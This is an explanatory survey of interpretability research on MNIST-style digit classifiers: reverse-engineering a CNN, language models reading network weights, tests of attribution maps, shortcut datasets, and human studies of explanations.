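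In February 2023 Casper therefore chose the problem for entrants. Casper invented a rule that labelled about half of the MNIST images 1 and the rest 0, trained a small CNN on these labels and published the network without the rule. The CNN classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. Entrants had the images but not the labels. Casper also hinted that one sentence could describe the rule and that a particular image of a 1 might help. To win, entrants had to explain how the network arrived at its answers and give evidence for the explanation, so finding the rule by other means would not be enough.

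Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the problem in about 24 hours of work. The network's answer depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is a weighted sum of the 200 units in the last hidden layer, so they concentrated on those units. They ran the network on the images and used principal component analysis to plot the units' activations in two dimensions. The points formed a V, with images the network labelled 0 near the corner and those it labelled 1 along the two arms.

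For each unit, they then generated an artificial image that activated it strongly. Many of these images looked like either a 1 or the negative of a 1, with light and dark reversed. When they added the hint image to the plot, it was the furthest point along one arm, and its negative lay exactly in the direction of the other arm.

This suggested that the network compared each image with the hint image. After some trial and error, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn settled on the score

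s = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − ½),

where c is the hint image with values from 0 to 1. The score equals the ink that overlaps the 1, minus half of all the ink. It is high for drawings with little ink outside the 1, and very low for those with a lot of ink elsewhere, such as a broad 0. Labelling an image 0 if its score fell between two thresholds, and 1 otherwise, matched the network's own answer for 96.2% of the images.

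Casper's rule used a different measure, the L1 distance, which adds up the differences |xᵢ − cᵢ| over all pixels. Images at a small or large distance from the hint image got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got 0. This is almost the same rule. Wherever cᵢ is exactly 0 or 1,

|xᵢ − cᵢ| = cᵢ − 2xᵢ(cᵢ − ½),

so the distance is a constant minus twice the score. The two measures differ only at the grey pixels on the edges of the stroke.

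### Testing the explanation by changing activations

A rule can match a network's answers without describing how the network works. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 units into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing useful. They then changed the activations to see whether each group had the predicted effect.

At first they set activations to zero, but this made the network label almost every image 1, because the detectors for the negative have activations below zero when they detect nothing, so zero counts as a partial detection. Setting each unit to its lowest activation on any image worked better. For images similar to the negative, switching off the 31 detectors reduced agreement with the original answers to 50%, no better than chance, while switching off the other 48 had hardly any effect. For images similar to the 1, the results were reversed.

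The strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Each of the 121 supposedly useless units got its activation from a random image. Each detector that should be inactive got its activation from another image for which it should also be inactive, and each one that should be active got its activation from an image with a similar score. With all these replacements made at once, the network still gave its original answer for 93% to 94% of images. The explanation covers most of the network's behaviour, but the answers for the other 6% to 7% of images depend on something else.

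Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but regretted providing the hint image. One entrant used the image to find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the image. This is hard to judge, because in their account, placing the image on the plot was an important step.

Pearce and colleagues later trained a bilinear network on a similar rule and recovered the rule from the weights alone. One eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the blue region of its eigenvector matched the target image while the red region matched the negative. They needed neither the images nor a hint, but their method does not work on Casper's CNN. The rule also suits a bilinear layer particularly well because it gives the same label to both extremes of a score, much as squaring a weighted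 sum gives a large result whether the sum is very positive or very negative.

Casper's second network, a small transformer, was trained on pairs of whole numbers labelled by a more complicated rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network produced its answers but could not recover the rule. They argued that the network had never learned it and instead filled in labels from nearby training examples.

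### Language models that read weights

Solving Casper's problem took two researchers many hours, so a language model that could do such work would be useful. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do some of it from the raw numbers. Without running any code, it read the 17,253 weights of a small network and named the game the network played, Breakout, with 99% confidence. It also changed 0.016% of a small language model's weights, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

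Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that the game task is easier than it sounds. The prompt labelled the network's inputs, for example as "agent" or "moving objects", and each first-layer weight belonged to a known square of the game's grid. Goedecke used three lines of code to turn these weights into images much like those of a linear classifier. In the Breakout image, the player's positions form a horizontal line at the bottom. Goedecke thinks most people could identify at least three of the games from such images. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that the evidence is uneven, since some of the eight experiments cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Takehi and colleagues published complete logs, so others can check the results.

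Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on networks closer to digit classifiers. Ahmed trained small CNNs of about 125,000 parameters on five image datasets and gave Claude all the weights as text, rounded to three decimals. Claude had no tools and did not see the class names. In most runs it had to name the dataset, but for the satellite images it had to describe the pictures and classes instead.

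| Network trained on | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos of animals and vehicles (two networks) | CIFAR-10 | 90%, 92% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| KMNIST, handwritten Japanese characters (two networks) | MNIST | 80%, 85% |
| Cats and dogs (two networks) | CIFAKE, another photo dataset; Cats vs Dogs | 30%, 35% |
| Fast food (three networks) | CIFAR-10 | 45%, 50%, 60% |
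| Satellite images | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

Claude's arithmetic was mostly accurate. Some networks had stopped training after three steps, which Claude worked out from their batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale activations using running estimates of their variance. Each estimate starts at 1, and every training step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new measurement. After three steps, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains, so estimates near 0.729 suggest about three steps.

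Claude also found good evidence that the two networks for Japanese characters were trained only on greyscale images, although the prompt described the input as colour. In a greyscale image the red, green and blue values are equal, so the weights for the three channels receive equal gradients and the gaps between them stay the same throughout training. With the usual starting weights, a gap can be at most 0.385, and the largest gaps in the two networks were 0.367 and 0.345. This evidence was weaker than Claude assumed, because the gaps in two networks trained on colour photos of fast food also stayed just below the limit.

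Claude made the final step, from light strokes on a dark background to MNIST, by guessing based on familiarity. Ahmed's preparation of the images made this guess more tempting. Claude estimated the background value at about −0.41 and compared it with the standard values, −0.42 for MNIST and −0.55 for KMNIST. Ahmed had added a blank border to the characters before scaling the pixel values, which moved the true background to −0.47, closer to the MNIST value. The question also asked Claude to name any well-known dataset that the data resembled, but Claude still described the characters as digits in a later run without that request.

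The clearest evidence that Claude was guessing came from a CIFAR-10 network whose outputs had been reordered. Claude correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which were the vehicles, but labeled them as the animals that normally have those numbers. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, on one model, and did not include a network trained on MNIST, so we don't know whether Claude's answers would differ between digits and Japanese characters. If it answers "MNIST" for both, a correct answer on digits would be weak evidence that it had worked this out from the weights. Following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader, and the results don't show what Claude could do with a calculator or code. Ahmed does not claim to refute Takehi and colleagues, who used another model and gave it labelled inputs.

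Special training can teach a language model to do part of the calculation. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained one to predict the outputs of tiny transformers, with about 2,000 parameters each, from their weights. When the model had to simulate a block of several operations at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it could reach while ignoring the block's weights. When it instead did one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time, with ordinary code connecting the steps, it predicted the outputs of new transformers with 99% accuracy.

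A linear digit classifier would make a simpler test for an untrained model. It has only 7,850 weights and biases, and a researcher could reorder its outputs before giving the model the parameters. A model that used the weights could work out the ten weight images and name the digit for each output, whatever the order, while one that relied on the usual order would get most of the names wrong. Ahmed also proposes asking the model for the exact logits on a specific input. For one handwritten digit, that would take 7,840 multiplications, most of them by zero.

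## Checking attribution maps against a known answer

An attribution map gives each pixel in a drawing a number for its contribution to the network's answer. A program calculates a separate map for each drawing, since no single weight image shows how a network with hidden layers scores a digit. Attribution maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a program produces them after training without changing the network. Different methods often give different maps for the same network and drawing, and a map that looks sensible can be wrong. Digits are useful for testing these methods because researchers can easily alter the images or add features to them, and so know beforehand which pixels a correct map should highlight.

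### Five ways to score a pixel

The simplest map is the input gradient,

gᵢ = ∂z/∂xᵢ,

where z is the logit for the digit in question and xᵢ is the ink at pixel i. It measures how quickly the logit would change if the pixel got slightly darker, and backpropagation calculates all 784 values in one pass. Another method, gradient times input, multiplies each value by the ink at that pixel to give xᵢgᵢ.

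Both methods can miss a pixel whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a score is 2x until x reaches 0.5 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 without the ink. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight path to the drawing x from a baseline image x̄, which is usually blank:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

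In the example, the gradient is 2 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the pixel gets a score of 1. The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the logits for the drawing and the baseline.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. Unit i receives

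Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / sⱼ) Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is its activation, wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j in the layer above, sⱼ is the total input to unit j and Rⱼ is that unit's share. If sⱼ is close to zero, the result can become enormous, so many programs add a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members:

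φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of pixels, and S runs over every set of pixels that leaves out pixel i. v(S) is the logit when the pixels in S keep their values and the others take baseline values. The result is the average change in the logit when pixel i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the pixels one at a time. With 784 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸³ possible sets S for each pixel, so programs can only approximate the result.

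The tiny classifier described earlier, which tells an 8 from a 3, shows how the methods differ. It uses only the two pixels that close the loops of the 8, each with a weight of 2, and its bias is −2. The table shows what each method assigns to each of these two pixels.

| Method | In the 8 | In the 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, blank baseline | 2 | 0 |
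| LRP | 2 | 0 |
| SHAP, baseline with half ink everywhere | 1 | −1 |

The gradient is the same for both drawings because the classifier is linear. The next three methods give the 3 a blank map, although the two gaps are the only reason the classifier classifies it as a 3. SHAP gives the gaps a negative score only because of its baseline, and integrated gradients would also give 1 and −1 with a half-inked baseline. All these numbers are correct, but some are measured against blank paper and others against a grey square.

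### Why a traced digit looks convincing

Most pixels in an MNIST image are blank. Gradient times input gives these pixels a score of zero regardless of the network, so the map always has the shape of the digit. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients and found that the shape of the input still dominated the result, especially when most of the image was blank. Integrated gradients with a blank baseline also gives blank pixels a score of zero. So does LRP in ReLU networks without biases, because it is then equivalent to gradient times input.

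A plain gradient map can also trace the strokes. In a CNN, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is the same throughout a blank area but changes at the edge of a stroke. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a network with a single random 3 by 3 filter can produce maps that look like the output of an edge detector, a standard image tool that needs no training.

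People expect a network to recognise a 7 by its bar and its diagonal, so they readily accept a map that highlights those strokes. In *Clarifying Model Transparency*, Raj (2025) presents a SHAP map of a 7 and attributes the network's answer to its "focus" on such strokes. Raj lists the accuracy of explanations among the field's open problems but reports no check of this map.

A correct map may also highlight blank areas of the image. Bach and colleagues scaled their digits so that blank pixels had the value −1 instead of 0, which let LRP score them. For a 4, the gap at the top counted strongly in favour of "four" and against "nine", since a line there would close the loop. A test that rewarded maps for staying on the strokes would penalise this map.

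### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

If a map is right, changing its highest-ranked pixels should affect the network's answer more than changing other pixels. Bach and colleagues tested this on an MLP with three hidden layers of 1,296 units, which classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. They calculated LRP maps for the threes and fours in the test set, about 2,000 images, then flipped pixels one at a time from ink to blank paper or from blank paper to ink.

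Changing the pixels with the highest scores first made the network's output for the correct digit fall sharply, while starting with the scores closest to zero made it fall very slowly. Changing only high-scoring blank pixels also made the output fall fast, and the threes turned into eights, which supports the claim that blank paper can be evidence. In a further test, changing the pixels of a 3 that counted most against "eight" eventually led the network to read the image as an 8. The same procedure failed to turn a 4 into a convincing 9 and produced a noisy blob on top of a stick.

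The main objection to deletion tests is that the altered images are unlike the training images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, note that this makes it impossible to be sure why the output changed. A network can fail on an image because it is unfamiliar, as CNNs do on shifted digits. Bach and colleagues' network was partly protected against this because it had been trained on images with 10% random specks, so a few changed pixels were nothing new. They also compared the effects of changing equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring pixels. But high-scoring pixels tend to lie next to one another, and changing them adds or removes whole strokes, so the two sets of altered images were probably not equally unfamiliar.

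Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains and tests a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has learned from images with missing pixels, if it does badly, the deleted pixels must have carried information. By this test, several methods, including the input gradient, did no better than a random ranking.

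ROAR has its own weaknesses. The new network may rely on different features from the original, whose map is being tested. If every part of an image is enough to identify the label, deleting any part makes no difference, and the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. The shape of the deleted area can also identify the label. If the program fills the area with grey, a 7-shaped hole identifies the digit about as well as the ink did.

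Shah and colleagues extended ROAR by training one network on only the top-ranked share k of the pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked share. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in test accuracy:

D(k) = accuracy with the top k − accuracy with the bottom k.

A random ranking gives a D(k) of zero on average. The input gradients of MLPs scored above zero on photographs of house numbers but about zero on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the MNIST format. For larger CNNs on colour photographs, D(k) was negative when k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. Gradients did much better in networks with adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. With 10% of pixels kept, adversarially trained MLPs scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than ordinary ones on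 the house numbers.

When Shah and colleagues skipped the retraining, the results varied with the type of network, which suggests that the objection to simple deletion tests matters in practice. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR still depends on the retrained networks learning the same features as the original.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

If a method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and one with random weights, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned, because the random network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working back toward the input, and comparing the map at each stage with the original.

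Their digit networks were a CNN with 99.2% test accuracy and an MLP with 98.7%. They also tested networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and on photographs. To compare two maps, they ranked the pixels in each by score and calculated the correlation between the rankings, once using signed scores and once using their absolute values.

The input gradient changed, as it should. Grad-CAM also changed. It is a coarser method that adds up the maps of a CNN's last convolutional layer, each weighted by its average gradient. Guided backpropagation, which calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each hidden unit on the way back, produces clean, sharp pictures, but they did not change on any dataset or network. The maps from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also stayed the same.

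With gradient times input and integrated gradients, scrambling the top layers soon destroyed the correlation between signed scores, so pixels no longer counted for or against the same class. But the maps remained similar if the signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird in a photograph was still visible after several rounds of scrambling. Someone who looked only at the brightness of the map would probably not notice that the network had lost what it had learned.

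In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Because the labels were random, the network did no better than chance on test images. They then compared its attribution maps for a handwritten 0 with those of a normally trained network. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, many signs changed, but the 0 remained clearly visible.

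The consequences can be more serious outside digit recognition. Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps from the trained network were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with random weights, so a doctor could not have used them to find a fault in the trained network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. When an image contains a single object on a blank background, a correct map of a trained network highlights the object, but a random network's map may outline it too, so the two maps can look alike even if the method works. The paper therefore put several objects in each image, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation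 highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. On this evidence, the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

This criticism concerns methods that fail, but a method can also pass without being right. An attribution program that scrambled its output in a way that depended on the weights would pass easily. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) still lists both tests as standard, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to the maps of a new network design. The latter concludes from the large change in the maps that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

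### BlockMNIST

A stricter check is to build images in which the relevant pixels are known. Shah and colleagues did this with BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two 28 by 28 blocks, stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with lines through it, which is the same in every image.

Networks trained on these images classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blanking out the square left almost every answer unchanged, which confirms that the networks relied on the digit. A correct map should therefore highlight only the digit. But the input gradients of an MLP and a ResNet-18 highlighted both the digit and the square. When Shah and colleagues put the digit on top in every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They call the problem feature leakage, because a map for one image also highlights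 places where the digit appears in other images.

A simplified version of the data shows how leakage arises. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and all the others are 0. A network that adds the first five numbers always gets the class right. Its gradient is 1 for each of those five, whichever one carries the signal, and 0 for the rest. Shah and colleagues proved that very wide MLPs with one hidden layer can end up with equal gradients for the first five numbers, and MLPs with 10,000 hidden units did so when trained.

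The gradient in this example is correct, since a change to any of the five numbers would change the output, but it does not show which number decided this particular answer. Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the simplified case, because the other four numbers are zero. It may not fix BlockMNIST, where the square also contains ink. Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and two other methods also highlighted the square, and LRP sometimes highlighted nothing else. Guided backpropagation failed here, though it did well on images with a digit and a shape. The difference may be due to whether the objects stay in fixed positions, but neither paper tested this.

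Adversarial training largely removed the leakage. The maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, except for LRP on ResNet-18. So a method that works on one network can fail on another with the same task and almost the same accuracy.

### Decoy MNIST and Colored MNIST

Attribution maps are often meant to reveal shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, planted one in MNIST. In Decoy MNIST, every training image has a 4 by 4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner, with brightness

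255 − 25y,

where y is the digit. A 0 gets a square of brightness 255 and a 9 gets one of 30. In the test images the brightness is random.

Their MLP, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, classified 96% of the test digits correctly after training on ordinary MNIST. After training on Decoy MNIST, it classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. In one example, the network misclassified a 7 as a 3, and the input gradient map revealed the problem by highlighting the square in the corner. LIME, which hides groups of pixels at random and fits a linear model to the changes in the output, also highlighted the square. It took 1.5 seconds per image, over 30,000 times as long as computing the gradient.

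The correct map is less certain here than in BlockMNIST. A network that used only the square would get about 10% of the test images right, so this one must have used the digit too. We can tell from the data that a shortcut is available, but not how much a given network depends on it for a given image. A researcher can measure that by changing the square's brightness and seeing whether the network's answer changes.

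Other researchers have used the name for different datasets, so their results are hard to compare. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in each corner, which lowers a network's accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) places a coloured feature beside the digit and swaps their positions at random.

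In Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by Arjovsky and colleagues, the shortcut is the digit's colour, so it occupies the same pixels as the digit. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how the dataset is made. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1, then a randomly chosen quarter of the labels are flipped. Each digit is coloured red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of one group of training images, 90% of the other, and only 10% of the test images.

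A classifier that identifies the shape perfectly is right 75% of the time in both training and the test, because 25% of the labels are wrong. One that uses only colour averages 85% in training, if the training groups are the same size, but gets 10% in the test. Ordinary training therefore favours colour. *Fishr* (2021) explains that 75% is the score to aim for.

Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset to test invariant risk minimization, a training method designed to find features that predict the label equally well in both training groups. The method has had mixed results. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found it no better than ordinary training on another coloured version of MNIST, where removing the colour worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the task, making colour the reliable feature and shape the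 unreliable one, and found that this made the method's failures easier to see.

Colored MNIST is a harder case for attribution maps than Decoy MNIST. The colour is in the same pixels as the strokes, so a map that traces the digit is equally consistent with a network that uses shape and one that uses colour. Separate maps for the red and green values could help, because in a linear classifier that uses only colour, the red and green weights would have opposite signs at every pixel. A map that adds the two values would hide this. Recolouring a digit and checking whether the prediction changes is simpler and needs no map.

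### Training a network to ignore marked pixels

A person who finds a shortcut in a map can use the map to correct the network. In explanatory interactive learning, the network classifies an image and a program shows the predicted label with an attribution map. The person corrects the label if it is wrong and marks any pixels the network should not have used. The program adds this feedback to the training data, trains the network further and picks more images.

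Ross and colleagues turned the marks into a penalty. Let Aₙᵢ be 1 if someone has marked pixel i of image n and 0 otherwise, and let pₙₖ be the probability that the network gives digit k for that image. Apart from a small amount of weight decay, the loss is

L = −Σₙ log pₙ(correct digit) + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)².

The first term rewards right answers. The second grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the probabilities, and λ sets its weight. Unmarked pixels add nothing to it. Ross and colleagues penalise gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding them on relevant ones, because even a relevant pixel can have a tiny gradient when the network gives its answer a very high probability.

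When the squares were marked in all the training images, test accuracy on Decoy MNIST returned to the level of ordinary MNIST. A validation set can't help choose λ if it contains the same shortcut, since a network that uses the shortcut will score well on it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend a value that makes the two terms about equally large. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

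They also tried a version that needs no marks. It trains one network, then trains another that is penalised for using the pixels where the first network's gradients were largest. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy reached on ordinary MNIST. Further rounds produced networks with other strategies, some of which relied on the squares again, so a person would still have to decide which network to trust.

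A small gradient guarantees only that small changes to a pixel have little effect, so a network could still respond to a large change in the square's brightness. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* combined the gradient penalty with training that makes the network resist larger changes to the marked area. On its version of Decoy MNIST, each technique alone worked better than ordinary training, and combining them worked far better than either.

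### Six methods compared

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of using such feedback on Decoy MNIST with a small CNN. Four penalise attribution on the marked squares, each using a different kind of map. One rewards attribution on the digit. The last adds copies of the training images with random values in the marked pixels, so that the square no longer predicts the label.

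Besides accuracy, they measured how much of the square's area each map highlighted, counting a pixel as highlighted if its score was above the average for all maps. They did this for three kinds of map on every network.

| Training | Test accuracy | Square highlighted: gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 78.9% | 23% | 39% | 60% |
| Penalty on gradient | 98.8% | 0% | 13% | 32% |
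| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 12% | 2% | 33% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 2% | 15% | 38% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 15% | 28% | 38% |
| Reward for using the digit | 96.6% | 12% | 47% | 54% |
| Altered copies | 98.9% | 7% | 15% | 37% |

The same CNN reached 98.8% on data without squares, so all six methods recovered most of the lost accuracy. The maps are harder to interpret. The gradient penalty reduced the gradient map's figure to zero, but training had minimised exactly that quantity. In the same network, Grad-CAM and LIME still highlighted part of the square. These maps probably exaggerate the square's remaining influence, since random brightness no longer lowered the network's accuracy. Maps can also understate its influence. In one example from the network without feedback, Grad-CAM did not highlight the square, so anyone relying on that map would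 have missed the shortcut.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the content of the feedback mattered. They marked a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of the image, away from both the digit and the squares, which should have had no effect. With the contextual decomposition penalty, accuracy still rose by 17.8 percentage points, almost as much as the 18.2 points from correct marks. The method's success is therefore weak evidence for the value of a person's corrections. With the influence function penalty, the same marks lowered accuracy by 22.1 points.

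Incomplete marks were less of a problem. When only the top half of each square was marked, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for full marks. The altered copies raised it by only 6.7 points instead of 20, because the unmarked half of the square still indicated the digit. The gradient penalty also needed only a few dozen marked images.

The results were weaker on harder images. On Fashion-MNIST with the same squares, accuracy was 58.3% without feedback and 58.2% with the reward method, but the gradient penalty restored it to 89.4%. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches beside the lesion are a known shortcut, no method improved accuracy. After training with the gradient penalty on the patches, the maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible second shortcut the researchers had not known about.

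Removing one shortcut can make a network depend more on another, according to earlier work cited in *MiMu* (2025). *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats detection as a separate first step, since nobody can mark a shortcut they haven't noticed. The experiments on Decoy MNIST skip this step. In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, a program given the squares' locations supplied all the marks, so it is still unclear how often a person looking at the maps would have found the squares.

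## Testing explanations on people

An attribution map can mark the right pixels and still not help the person looking at it. Testing whether it helps requires an experiment with people, which most work on explanations doesn't include. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database for papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Of the 18,254 they found, they counted only 128 (0.7%) that had tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because they read only the 253 papers with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and their search terms did not include "user study". They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers that put the share at one in five.

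Experiments that test explanations on people are cheaper to run with digits than with X-rays. Almost anyone can see when a network misreads a digit, so researchers can recruit participants online, while the same experiment on X-rays would need radiologists. But these participants can find the mistakes without an explanation, which limits how well the results generalize to people who need one.

### Similar digits as explanations

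Most of the studies on digits use example-based explanations, which support the network's answer with similar images from the training set. If the network classifies a drawing as a 9, the screen might show three training images of 9s.

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, chose the examples with a "twin system", which pairs a CNN with a search for nearest neighbours. For each unit j in the last hidden layer, the program calculates

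cⱼ = aⱼuⱼₖ,

where aⱼ is the unit's activation and uⱼₖ is its weight to digit k, the network's answer. Each product is one unit's contribution to the logit for that digit. The program then looks for the training images with the most similar contributions. Two drawings can be close by this measure even if their pixels differ, as long as the same units raise the logit by similar amounts.

The three examples don't show what caused the CNN's answer. A CNN doesn't look up stored images when it classifies a drawing, and removing these examples from the training set might not change the answer.

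In the usual task, participants see a digit and the network's answer, with or without three examples. They rate how much they agree that the answer is correct, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Researchers call this a debugging task, although participants don't change the network.

### Two experiments with 349 people

Ford, Kenny and Keane ran this task twice, varying the share of wrong answers that participants saw. The control group saw three labelled images unrelated to the drawing instead of similar ones.

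| Experiment | Participants | Wrong answers shown | Rating of wrong answers, similar examples | Rating of wrong answers, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 3%, 30% or 60% | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 184 | 4% to 28% | 1.40 | 1.24 |

In both experiments, similar examples made wrong answers seem slightly more correct but did not change ratings of right answers. A difference of 0.20 is equivalent to one rating in five moving up by a single step, and both groups still clearly recognised the wrong answers as wrong.

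The examples did not raise trust in the classifier either. But once its error rate rose above 4%, participants trusted it less and rated it as less correct and less reasonable. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, report the same pattern in three studies, with the decline starting at 3%.

Participants were asked whether the network's answer was correct, so an explanation that helped them find mistakes would have lowered their ratings of wrong answers. The examples may have made the mistakes easier to understand instead. Suppose the network reads a sloppy 4 as a 9, and the examples are three 9s with equally open loops. A participant learns that some 9s in the training set look like this, which helps explain the mistake, but the answer is equally wrong in both groups. The effect does little damage on digits, because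 people can see the mistake for themselves. Someone who couldn't tell a 4 from a 9 would have to rely on the examples, which make the network's answer look plausible.

### Examples that hide mistakes

In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 people without special knowledge of birds to accept or reject a classifier's answers about bird photographs. One group saw five examples of the species the classifier had named, and the other saw one example of each of the five species it rated most probable.

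| Examples shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the named species | 91% | 22% |
| One from each of five species | 80% | 49% |

When people saw examples of only one species, they accepted most of the wrong answers, since many species look alike and people had no others to compare. Seeing examples from other species made people more suspicious of answers, including right ones. Both groups saw examples, so the study can't show whether seeing five birds of one species is worse than seeing none.

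Other studies disagree about whether explaining by example helps people. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) concludes that examples can make people overconfident in wrong suggestions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), however, participants decided more accurately with examples than with explanations based on features, probably because they could also see what the AI had predicted for each example. When the AI had been wrong about both examples, participants often overrode it, and they were right to do so. A digit demonstration could do the same by showing similar digits and marking the ones the network misclassifies. These digits would have to come from outside the training set, because a trained network classifies nearly all of its training digits correctly.

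### Digits that participants couldn't read

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested how much the results depend on the digits being familiar. They showed 96 native English speakers the network's answers for MNIST digits and for digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each person judged 21 digits in each script, nine of which the network had got wrong, and always saw three similar examples. Before each half, participants saw an average image of every digit with its name. Half the participants started with each script, and the order made no difference.

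| | MNIST, right answers | Kannada, right answers | MNIST, wrong answers | Kannada, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Judged correctly | almost 100% | 90% | 77% | 43% |
| Rated helpfulness of examples (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds per digit | 11.5 | 13.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Participants caught 77% of the mistakes on familiar MNIST digits but only 43% on Kannada ones. These percentages seem to leave out undecided ratings of 3. The 96 participants should have produced 1,152 ratings of right answers for each script, but Ford and Keane count 1,144 for MNIST and 1,097 for Kannada. If undecided ratings were also left out for wrong answers, most of the remaining ratings of Kannada mistakes judged the network to be correct.

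Participants spent just as long on the mistakes in both scripts, so they didn't miss the Kannada ones by rushing. Their trust in the network also didn't differ significantly between the scripts.

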